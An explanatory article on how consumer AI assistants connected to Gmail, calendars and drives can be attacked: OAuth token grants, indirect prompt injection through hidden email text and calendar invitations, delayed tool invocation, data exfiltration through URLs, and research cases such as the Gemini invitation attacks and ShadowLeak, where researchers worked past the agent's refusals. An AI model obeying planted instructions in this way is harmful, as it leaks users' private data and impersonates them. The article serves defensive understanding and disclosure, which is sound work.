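# Identity-based attacks on consumer AI assistants connected to email, calendar and cloud accounts

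## How an assistant gets access to personal accounts

A consumer AI assistant is a chat program that an individual sets up under a personal account, with no administrator overseeing it. Examples include ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Claude from Anthropic. All four can read their users' email, calendars and stored files, and they can increasingly act in those accounts too, for instance by sending mail. In an identity-based attack on an assistant, the attacker acts under the victim's identity and permissions. The attacker can do this without the victim's email password, by steering the assistant, tricking the user into granting access, or stealing an account or the credentials behind it.

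In an ordinary case, a woman connects her Gmail and Google Calendar to ChatGPT, typing her Google password only into Google's own sign-in page. She then asks what is on this week. ChatGPT lists a dentist's appointment, two meetings and a school trip that she had never put in the calendar, having found the trip's date in an email. To produce this answer, OpenAI's software had to open a mailbox kept by Google.

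### The grant, step by step

ChatGPT connects to a user's mailbox through a connector, which OpenAI now calls an "app". The connector relies on OAuth, the standard protocol for delegated access, which lets software act in an account on the user's behalf without holding the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which an outside application needed the user's password and typically stored it in readable form. The password gave the application access to the whole account, and the user could not limit that access to one kind of data or to one month. The only way to cut off a single application was to change the password, which cut off all of them. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential.

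An assistant gets access to a personal account when the user consents. In ChatGPT, the user picks the app in settings, signs in to the account, and reviews the permissions on the provider's authorization screen, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. Each permission corresponds to a scope, a named set of things that the application may do. In Google's list of Gmail scopes, one allows an application to view messages and settings, and another only to send mail. A broader scope, `gmail.modify`, allows it to read, compose and send mail, and excludes little except immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google puts the read-only scope in its "restricted" class, which carries the heaviest review of developers, and the send-only scope in the lighter "sensitive" class. This ranking makes sense if the main concern is a developer hoarding private mail,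 but less so if an attacker might manipulate the assistant into sending it.

Google's guide for developers recommends requesting each scope only when a feature needs it. For example, a program that saves events should not request calendar access until the user presses the button to add one. ChatGPT lets users choose which Google apps to connect, but they must approve every permission it requests for each app, and OpenAI tells anyone who left a box unticked to go back and choose "Select all". Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that ChatGPT requests `gmail.modify` for Gmail and `calendar.events` for the calendar, both of which allow more than viewing. A user who connects both apps just to get a list of appointments therefore also gives ChatGPT the technical ability to send mail in her name.

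Once she agrees, Google issues a token, a digital credential that an application presents to use its access. For an application that runs on a server, her browser usually carries a short-lived code back to the application, which exchanges it for an access token and a refresh token. The access token is a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. ChatGPT attaches it to each request for her messages or events. Google returns the data after checking that the token is valid and covers the request, so a token for the calendar alone can't be used to read her contacts.

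In Hardt's specification, the server that holds the data validates the token "and if valid, serves the request". It does not check whether the user wanted that particular request. Google receives the same token whether the user asked for a search or a stranger induced the assistant to run it.

Access tokens expire quickly, so the application uses the refresh token to get new ones from Google's authorization server. The user doesn't need to sign in again or be present, so an assistant can work while its user is asleep. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives. According to OpenAI's page on Google data, the user can limit such a task to certain senders or subjects. Without that limit, anyone who knows the user's address can trigger the task by emailing the user.

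ChatGPT also has its own permission settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask", through automatic reading and automatic "low-risk" actions, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some individual apps or accounts and labels as carrying elevated risk. Under the stricter settings, the user must approve a confirmation prompt before the assistant sends an email or changes a file. These settings do not affect the access granted through Google, so a user who switches to "Always ask" has not revoked ChatGPT's permission to send mail.

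### Why a new password may not end the access

People who suspect an intruder usually change their password first. This may not shut out an application with delegated access, because the application never had the password and does not need it.

Whether a password change cuts off an application's access depends on the provider and on the application's scopes. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password revokes both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes. Exceptions include scripts built on Google's Apps Script, even those that read mail. The rule originated in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (Winser and Chun, 2016), an announcement for organisations' accounts. Google first planned to cover a broader set of scopes but limited the rule to mail to avoid disrupting administrators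 and users. A token that combines several scopes is revoked entirely if at least one of them concerns mail.

It follows that a grant covering only the calendar or only Drive can survive a password change, though Google does not say so explicitly. An older Google list of reasons for a token to fail, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, supports this because it mentions a changed password only for tokens that contain Gmail scopes. If the woman in the example connected Gmail and her calendar through a single grant, a new password ends ChatGPT's access to both. If she connected them separately, ChatGPT probably loses access to her mail but keeps access to her calendar.

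Microsoft's rules are less clear. According to its developer documentation, a refresh token lasts 90 days by default in most situations, and each use returns a new one. A table there shows that when a user changes their password, Microsoft revokes tokens obtained with that password, but tokens issued to "confidential clients" remain valid. That term normally means applications that run on a server and can keep a secret, which would include a cloud-hosted assistant. However, the documentation is written with organisations' accounts in mind, and there is some evidence that personal accounts behave differently. In the Microsoft forum thread *Refresh token expiration*, a developer whose calendar application served personal accounts complained that his tokens did expire when users changed their passwords, contrary to what he had read. One complaint is weak evidence, but it makes it unwise to tell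 Outlook.com users either that changing their password will end an assistant's access or that it won't.

Revoking the grant itself is more dependable. She can see what each linked app can access on a page in her Google account and select "Remove access" there, or she can disconnect the account from within ChatGPT. Neither step deletes data the app has already received. Google warns that an app may keep data the user shared with it earlier, and OpenAI's help pages state that disconnecting does not delete existing conversations or saved memories. If ChatGPT summarised a medical letter in March and she disconnects Gmail in April, the summary remains in her chat history, where anyone who gets into her ChatGPT account can read it.

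### Access from inside the same company

ChatGPT and Claude reach Gmail as third parties, meaning that one company runs the assistant, another stores the mail, and a token connects them. Gemini has first-party access, since Google runs both. Its connections to Google's own apps start switched off, and its agent, Spark, requires the user to have connected Google Workspace, the family of services that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), a Google announcement for Australia, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says Spark works with Gmail and Docs with "zero setup required". The user still only has to turn on the connection in an account where they have already signed in, and no outside company receives a token for the mailbox.

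With Gemini, no outside company has to store tokens for the user's Google account, which removes one target for thieves. However, anyone who takes over the Google account gets both the mailbox and the assistant. This arrangement also doesn't protect against malicious emails, which Gemini reads just as ChatGPT does.

Gemini Spark also shows that scopes don't always describe everything an assistant can reach. Spark is an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a schedule or when an event occurs. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, it can forward and reply to email, cancel calendar events, and rename or delete files in Drive. It can also work through the user's own Chrome browser, which gives it access to every site where the user is signed in, including banks and shops that never offered a connector. When Spark instead uses a remote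 browser on Google's computers, Google saves that browser's cookies for later sessions, including those that keep the user signed in to websites.

Google describes Spark as experimental and has designed it to ask for confirmation before sending messages, modifying data or making purchases. Google also says on Spark's help page that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

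### What the products connect to in 2026

Write access has spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation still described Claude's Gmail connector as unable to create, send or modify messages. By August, the Tom's Guide article *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported that the same connector could send, reply to and forward them. Claude also connects to Google Calendar and Drive, and Anthropic states that Claude opens these accounts only when a user's request calls for it.

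ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, Google Calendar, Contacts and Drive. It also has two apps for Microsoft accounts, which OpenAI describes in *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck reports that since 28 August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so ChatGPT can use a personal inbox and a work inbox in the same conversation. An employer's administrator can block the work account, but a personal account has no administrator who could do the same.

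Copilot uses both kinds of access. As of May 2026, Microsoft's help page listed connectors from the consumer version to Microsoft's own OneDrive and Outlook.com, and to Gmail and Google's Drive, Calendar and Contacts. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the connectors' release to test users of the Windows app in autumn 2025. *I unleashed Copilot on my Microsoft and Google accounts*, a review circulated under Briefly's name, reports that the Microsoft services connected almost without friction, while for Gmail the reviewer could separately allow or refuse reading messages, sending mail and managing drafts. If the choice still works that way, users can let Copilot read their Gmail without letting it send mail, which ChatGPT's all-or-nothing request doesn't allow.

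According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark had a broad international release on 17 June, with a long list of excluded countries, and Google added custom connections to outside services on 29 June. By late August, only the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were still excluded. The ordinary Gemini app also connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and to more than 50 outside services such as OpenTable and Instacart.

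### Three routes for an attacker

Suppose a stranger emails the woman about a parcel before she asks about her week. Below the visible text, the stranger has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, which she doesn't notice. It instructs any AI assistant that reads the email to find her latest bank statement and send it to an outside address. ChatGPT retrieves the email because it arrived this week, and if the model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction, it searches for the statement. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Google's help page for Spark warns users of a similar outcome, in which an agent sends their Gmail messages to an external service without their knowledge.

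An attacker who steers the assistant with content, as in this example, needs no password or token, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. The assistant then carries out the attacker's instructions using its own access to the user's accounts, a pattern known in computer security as the confused deputy. Changing the password does not prevent this, because the attacker does not use it. A confirmation prompt may help if the assistant asks for confirmation before the harmful step and the user reads the prompt.

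Some attacks rely on tricking the user into opening or granting something. The woman might click a link that opens her assistant with a request already typed in, or approve a malicious application that presents itself as a calendar tool. In the second case, the consent screen is Google's real one, she signs in properly, and Google issues a valid token to the malicious application. A second sign-in factor does not protect her, because she completes that step herself. The application then appears among her linked apps, where she can remove it if she checks the list.

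An attacker who steals the account or its tokens does not have to manipulate the assistant's model. An intruder who gets into a user's ChatGPT account can request data in plain language through the connectors already in place, and can also read the user's old conversations. In the common form of OAuth, possession of an access token is enough to use it, so an intruder who copies one can use it directly until it expires. A refresh token lasts longer, but if Google issued it to an application on a server, the thief normally also needs that application's secret, so the company that stores both is the worthwhile target.

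These attacks therefore need different remedies. Deleting the parcel email removes the planted instruction but does not affect a stolen token. Removing a rogue application from the Google account does not remove an intruder from the ChatGPT account. For that, she has to end the intruder's sessions there and secure that sign-in, whether or not she changes her Google password.

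## Why an assistant can obey a stranger's message

The parcel email does harm only if ChatGPT treats a stranger's sentence as an instruction and Google then carries out the request ChatGPT makes. The second failure existed long before language models.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics for Tymshare in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned its name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite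 the billing file.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on his behalf. Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare's licence and the permissions of whoever was running it, which it could not tell apart. He rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files, and a ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. He prefers capabilities, which are references that each identify one particular file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he would have none for the billing file and so could not direct the compiler to write there.

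ChatGPT plays the role of the compiler here, and Google plays the role of the operating system. By checking the token, Google can confirm that the application is allowed to act, but not whether it is following the woman's instruction or the stranger's. A Gmail scope is also about as broad as the compiler's licence, because it permits a kind of action across the whole mailbox rather than a single action, such as one reply to one person.

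Tymshare's programmers could repair their compiler because they knew which part of the code wrote the statistics and which part wrote the customer's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate parts. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

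### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is an attack on databases. A website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a command written in SQL, the language that databases use. If an attacker types a piece of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database treats that text as a name whatever it contains. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), this defence depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a program tell commands from contents. English has no such grammar, and "Send me the latest statement" is the same sentence whether the user types it or a stranger's email contains it.

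A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved emails as one continuous sequence of text, and it predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the emails as data and train the model to give them less authority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but it still can, because training doesn't guarantee that it will treat marked text as data.

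Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. A model first converts each text fragment into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Later stages of the model mix in information from the surrounding text. Suppose an ideal observer must judge from these numbers alone whether a fragment came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely at the outset. The lowest error rate it can reach is

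P_error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the numbers from trusted text differ in distribution from those of untrusted text. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. At 0 the observer can only guess and is wrong half the time. At 0.9 it is wrong once in twenty, and only at 1 is it never wrong.

Instructions and emails share a vocabulary, so their initial vectors must partly overlap. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the later numbers also overlap. These numbers matter more to the model's decision because they carry the context. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that a model could ever separate instructions from emails perfectly, but it gives no estimate of how often a real assistant will fail.

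Researchers first studied prompt injection mainly as something people did to chatbots they were using, by typing text that overrode the developer's rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat feature, which followed instructions hidden on a web page the user had open, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. They argued that when a model processes text retrieved from outside, it is like running a program written by a stranger. They considered email an especially direct route, because an attacker can send the text to a chosen victim without waiting for a search to retrieve it.

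### What the attacker controls

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, set out formally what an email assistant has in front of it when it chooses an action. They call this the decision context, and at step t it is

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

- P_sys is the system prompt, the developer's standing text about the assistant's role and its use of tools.
- I_u is the user's current instruction, here the question of what is on this week.
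- M_t is the mailbox content available to the model at that step, including message bodies, headers and attachments. It is empty until the assistant has fetched something.
- Ω is the set of mailbox tools the assistant can use, such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting.

From this context the model infers what Wu and colleagues call the operational state of the mailbox, written E_t here, for instance that everything is normal or that a delivery has failed. It then selects an action:

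a_t = π(P_sys, I_u, M_t, E_t, Ω)

The symbol π stands for how the model chooses an action, a_t. This action is either a mailbox operation or a harmless fallback, such as a refusal or a plain text reply.

The stranger can write only to M_t, not to OpenAI's rules, the woman's question or the list of tools. But the model's choice of action depends on all of these together, so his text can still affect it. If his email bluntly orders the assistant to forward a bank statement, the order conflicts with both P_sys and I_u, and safety training also makes the model less likely to obey it. Wu and colleagues found that such orders usually fail. Emails that imitated a technical notice from the mail system succeeded far more often in their tests. In those cases, the model inferred a fault (a false E_t) and treated the harmful action as a repair it had to make before finishing the user's task.

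The formula does not record how far the model should trust each part of M_t. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and attributes every attack in them that uses an agent's tools to this omission, because tool results reach the model's planning without a trust label. One person classified all the papers, so "every" may be an overstatement. The diagnosis still fits email well, since the same search returns messages from the school and from strangers.

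### One inbox, four sets of permissions

How much an attacker can do depends on what is in Ω. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can read private data, encounter an instruction to steal it, and send it to an attacker. An email connector supplies the first two, because a mailbox contains private material and anyone who knows the address can send messages to it.

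If the woman's assistant can only read her mail, and its chat window neither loads outside images nor shows links, the stranger has no way to collect her bank statement. He can still corrupt the answers she gets. For example, a summary of her week might leave out the school trip, or tell her to pay an overdue electricity bill on a website that he runs. Wu and colleagues call this "deceptive output". A confirmation prompt does not prevent it, because the assistant takes no action that needs confirming. If the chat window does load images or show links, the stranger can also steal data, even though the assistant can only read mail. Willison points out that the address behind an image or a link can carry the stolen data. An image sends the data as soon as it loads, but a link sends it only if she clicks.

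Web access completes the trifecta even if the assistant has no permission to send mail. The assistant can find the statement and then request a page from the stranger's server with the account details written into the URL, which leaves no trace in her Sent folder. Web access also lets the stranger keep his email short and innocent-looking. Greshake and colleagues describe staged attacks in which a small first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

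Even without web access, an assistant with permission to read and send email can send the statement to the stranger. He can also use it to impersonate her, by having it find the people she writes to most and send them a fraudulent request for money. The request comes from her account, so a friend who checks the sender's address will find nothing wrong. Restricting the assistant to known recipients doesn't fully solve this. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that such a rule could keep data inside an organisation but would not stop a forged message asking a colleague to approve something sensitive. The attack may also spread if the friend's own assistant reads the message and follows an instruction inside it, as Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023.

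Permission to delete lets the attacker hide what he has done. The assistant can remove the parcel email, the copy in the Sent folder and the replies from puzzled friends. It can also do damage directly, by deleting a message with a deadline in it. The `gmail.modify` scope that ChatGPT requests comes close to this fourth set of permissions, but it does not let the assistant bypass the trash. The woman might therefore recover the evidence if she knew to look there.

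If the product shows a confirmation prompt, the user can stop the assistant before it sends or deletes anything. Wu and colleagues examined 63 email applications and found that 57 carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to approve each one.

### Why a mailbox is worth more than its contents

Wu and colleagues describe email as the "root of trust for digital identity". Many websites verify users who have forgotten their password by emailing them a link, and some also email login codes. Anyone who can read the mailbox while a link or code is still valid can therefore impersonate its owner on those sites.

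An attacker could use the woman's assistant to take over her account at a shop. He enters her email address and says he has forgotten the password, so the shop emails her a reset link. In another email, he plants an instruction for the assistant to find that message and forward him the link. He then chooses a new password and locks her out. Willison gives a similar example, in which an attacker emails the assistant instructions to forward password resets and then delete them from the inbox. His example is hypothetical, but each step uses only permissions that assistants already have.

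Stealing a reset link or code is harder than stealing an old bank statement because links and codes usually expire, and the assistant has to read both messages before then. The attacker needs luck if the assistant works only when the user asks it something, but if it runs a task whenever new mail arrives, as ChatGPT can, he can start that task by sending an email. He still couldn't get into accounts that also require a code from an app on her phone. For other accounts, using a reset link requires only the second of the four permission sets, reading and web access. A user who agrees to "read" access may believe she is exposing only her correspondence, but she is also exposing her accounts with shops, social networks and other services that use her inbox to identify her.

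### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company reasons that a browser agent meets untrusted text in an almost unlimited number of places and that attackers adapt to each defence. OpenAI trained a model to attack its own agent. In one attack the model found, a malicious email was waiting in the user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found. Repeating this process makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but it can't prove that none are left.

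OpenAI has a commercial interest in calling the flaw permanent, since doing so lowers what customers expect it to fix. The NCSC does not sell an assistant, and its argument rests on how the models work. The NCSC's David C argues that SQL injection can be cured completely because databases handle commands and contents differently. Language models do not, so training, filters and markings all try to impose a distinction that is absent from the technology. He concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have such a cure, and he advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the job.

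*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about one kind of defence, filters that rewrite text before the model sees it. If such a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged a prompt at the edge of what is safe, because safe prompts can come ever closer to it. The filter can also do little about prompts just beyond the edge. The argument does not cover training, changes to the model's design, or filters that reject suspicious messages outright, and the prompt at the edge is only borderline.

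These arguments concern the model and its input, and none of them shows that a system built around a fallible model must be unsafe. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude from their theorem any system in which separate software, outside the model's control, decides which actions to allow. David C recommends such limits, and he approvingly quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger has no right to send mail from the woman's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not have that right either.

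Beurer-Kellner and colleagues develop this reply most fully. They accept that training and detection will remain probabilistic, and ask what an attacker can achieve once the model has been fooled. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. One way to ensure this is to have the assistant fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to the boss's address, and ordinary software enforces that plan. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a mailbox search or change the recipient, even if it fools the model, because the model no longer controls either.

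This guarantee is partial, because the malicious entry can still change what the email to the boss contains. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only alter how the assistant uses a tool the task already requires. A fixed list of steps stops the first kind but may not stop the second. For example, if the user asks the assistant to answer an email from the attacker, the task already requires searching the mailbox and replying to the attacker, and a hidden instruction might add private details to the reply. If the user tells the assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can give the assistant orders. *AttriGuard* places such cases outside the scope of its defence.

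Such restrictions also make an assistant less useful, because it can no longer change course in response to what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models, the kind OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sell, can offer reliable guarantees. Guarantees are easiest to get for narrow tasks. ChatGPT has to read the woman's calendar and mail to tell her what is on this week, but it does not have to send anything, open a web page or display an image from an outside server. Software that withheld those abilities until she had her answer could guarantee that the bank statement was not leaked, but the answer could still be false.

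## Demonstrated attacks through emails, invitations and notifications

For the parcel email to work, the woman only has to ask her assistant her usual question about the week. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried attacks of this kind on Gemini, ChatGPT and several smaller assistants. In each case the attacker only had to send something, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a text message. Most of the researchers told the company and waited to publish until it had blocked the attack, so the exact messages they used should no longer work.

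### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini on the web, the Gemini mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. Their attacker needs a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address. They wanted to disprove what they considered a common belief in the industry, that attacks on commercial AI systems require expert knowledge, inside access and expensive hardware.

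Most of the attacks began with a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for Gemini. If the victim's calendar displays invitations from everyone, which is the default, Gemini reads the title when the victim asks about upcoming events. Google offers stricter settings that display an invitation only if the recipient knows the sender or has responded to it, but Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default. They also point out that the known-sender setting would not block invitations from a spouse, a boss or a former friend, any of whom might want to know where the victim is.

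These attacks work only if the victim asks Gemini about meetings or email, which many people do several times a day. Nassi and colleagues therefore call them "1/2-click" attacks, though other researchers call this kind of attack zero-click.

Google had built Gemini with some protection against planted instructions. A main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes parts of it to separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, the lights and heating in Google Home, and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context is separate. But agents return their results to the orchestrator, so when the Calendar agent read the malicious event title, the planted text reached the model that could start the other agents.

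Such text alone still did not make Gemini start an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers bypassed this limit with delayed tool invocation, a technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. They planted an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user's next ordinary remark, such as "thanks", before acting.

Nassi and colleagues sort their scenarios into five classes:

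- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation.
- Long-term memory poisoning plants something in Gemini's saved information, so it carries over into later conversations.
- In tool misuse, the agent that read the malicious text does the damage with its own tools, as when the Calendar agent deletes an event.
- In automatic agent invocation, text that one agent read sets off another, so a calendar entry can open a window through Google Home.
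- Automatic app invocation goes outside the assistant altogether and opens another app on the phone, which Gemini could do only on Android.

| Class | Scenario | Basis in the paper | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini reads abuse aloud | Demonstrated | High |
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini promotes an investment | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini offers a phishing link | Argued from the investment test | Very high |
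| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini repeats disinformation in later chats | Cited from Rehberger | Low |
| Tool misuse | Gemini deletes or adds calendar events | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gemini opens the windows at home | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gemini turns on the boiler | Demonstrated | High |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gemini turns on the lights | Demonstrated | High |
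| Automatic app invocation | The phone downloads a file | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | The phone reveals its approximate location | Demonstrated | High |
| Automatic app invocation | The phone streams video of the user over Zoom | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | The browser leaks meeting titles | Demonstrated | Very high |
| Automatic app invocation | The browser leaks email data | Demonstrated | Critical |
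| Automatic app invocation | The attack spreads as a worm | Argued from the email test | Critical |

The paper's introduction describes all fourteen scenarios as demonstrated, with videos, but the descriptions in later sections support only eleven. The phishing and worm scenarios are reasonable extensions of successful tests, but they were not themselves tested against Gemini's safeguards.

The two data thefts took less than their names suggest. In both, Gemini put private details into a web address and opened it in the phone's browser, so the attacker could read them in his server's log. The calendar attack took the titles of six meetings, and the email attack took the subject line of one message. Even a subject line can contain a login code, but the researchers did not show Gemini copying a whole mailbox. Gemini needed only to read the user's data and open a web page, so neither theft required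 permission to send email.

### How the paper scores risk

Nassi and colleagues assessed the risk of these attacks with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood separately, then used a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

The study rates an attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact from negligible to critical and keeps only the highest rating. Operational impact means disruption to the user's life. Financial harm is critical above $10,000. Privacy harm is severe if the attacker gets calendar events and critical if the attacker gets emails, passwords or live video.

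Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores below are for the theft of email data, first for Gemini as the researchers found it and then with the defences they propose.

| Factor | What a score of 3 means | As found | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A layperson could do it | 2 | 1 |
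| Window of opportunity | The attack can happen at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs only public information | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | 2 | 2 |

As found, the average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The privacy impact of losing emails is critical, and the other three kinds of harm are negligible, so the overall impact is critical. In the matrix, "very likely" and "critical" together give a critical risk.

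Thirteen of the fourteen scenarios share this likelihood score because the attacker does much the same thing in all of them. The exception is phishing, where the victim must also type in a password or card number. This lowers its user interaction score to 0 and its average to about 2.2, which counts as "likely", so its risk is rated very high instead of critical.

The paper's best-known result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Its list puts ten of the fourteen in that range, which is 71%, though the difference hardly matters. The table of results lists the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email, so the 73% may come from counting eleven out of fifteen.

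The 73% is mostly a count of scenarios whose impact the researchers judged to be moderate or worse. The matrix rates any "likely" threat as high once its impact is at least moderate, so taking a point off every threat's likelihood total would leave the same ten in the high-to-critical range. The count includes the lights coming on and Gemini reading out an insult, as well as a stranger watching through the phone's camera. The critical rating for open windows also assumes the home has internet-connected windows.

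In this paper, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to mount. The six scores don't measure how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions or how many people are attempting such attacks, so the 73% is not a person's chance of becoming a victim. An invitation that worked once in fifty tries would still score 2.5, as long as it was easy to write and the victim asked an everyday question.

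The proposed defences include separating the agents' contexts more strictly, asking for confirmation when outside content leads to an action, and comparing what Gemini would do with and without that content. Nassi and colleagues estimate that an attacker facing all of these defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, knowledge of how Google had built the defences, and months of preparation. The average likelihood score then falls to 7/6 (1.17), which counts as "unlikely", and the risk of email theft falls from critical to medium. This score depends on a judgement about future attackers and is close to the band's upper limit of 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the risk to high.

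### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and met the researchers online in March. By June, when it supplied a statement for the paper, Google had extended confirmation prompts to risky operations on a user's data, across apps and on home devices. It had also improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and deployed classifiers, separate models that scan content for malicious instructions.

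Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held, but gave no figures. In its statement, Google called the paper's scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own working accounts. It also credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

### One email to Deep Research

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. A user can have it search the web and her Gmail in the same task. *ShadowLeak*, published by Radware, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, describes how one email could exploit that combination.

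Radware's test inbox held a personnel email with an employee's name and home address. It also held an email from the attacker containing instructions that can be invisible to a human reader. The user asked Deep Research to study the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent read both emails, then sent the employee's details to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. It did not ask for approval, and nothing appeared on the screen.

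The first versions of the attack failed. When the email simply told Deep Research to send the data to an outside address, the agent recognised the request as malicious and refused. Radware found it relatively easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to open a suspicious address with personal details attached. The researchers overcame these obstacles one at a time, using the part of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to see what was happening at each stage. They report that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but do not say how many tests they ran.

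In earlier attacks, the victim's own computer usually sent out the data, in the address of an image that the assistant displayed. PromptArmor, another security firm, documented an attack on Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, that sent all the inbox emails from the last hour to the attacker's Google form. The request that carried the emails appeared in the user's network logs. A similar flaw in the writing assistant Grammarly mattered less, because it appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions.

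In ShadowLeak, by contrast, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's laptop could not have detected it. OpenAI restricted which outside images ChatGPT could load, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

Radware's notice *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to "enterprise Gmail", using invented personnel data. The attack needs only an agent that can read mail and open web pages, so personal accounts connected to such an agent were presumably exposed too. Radware also expects the technique to work through calendars, shared files and chat messages, but it demonstrated the attack only in Gmail.

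Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reported the fix.

### The same theft after a fix

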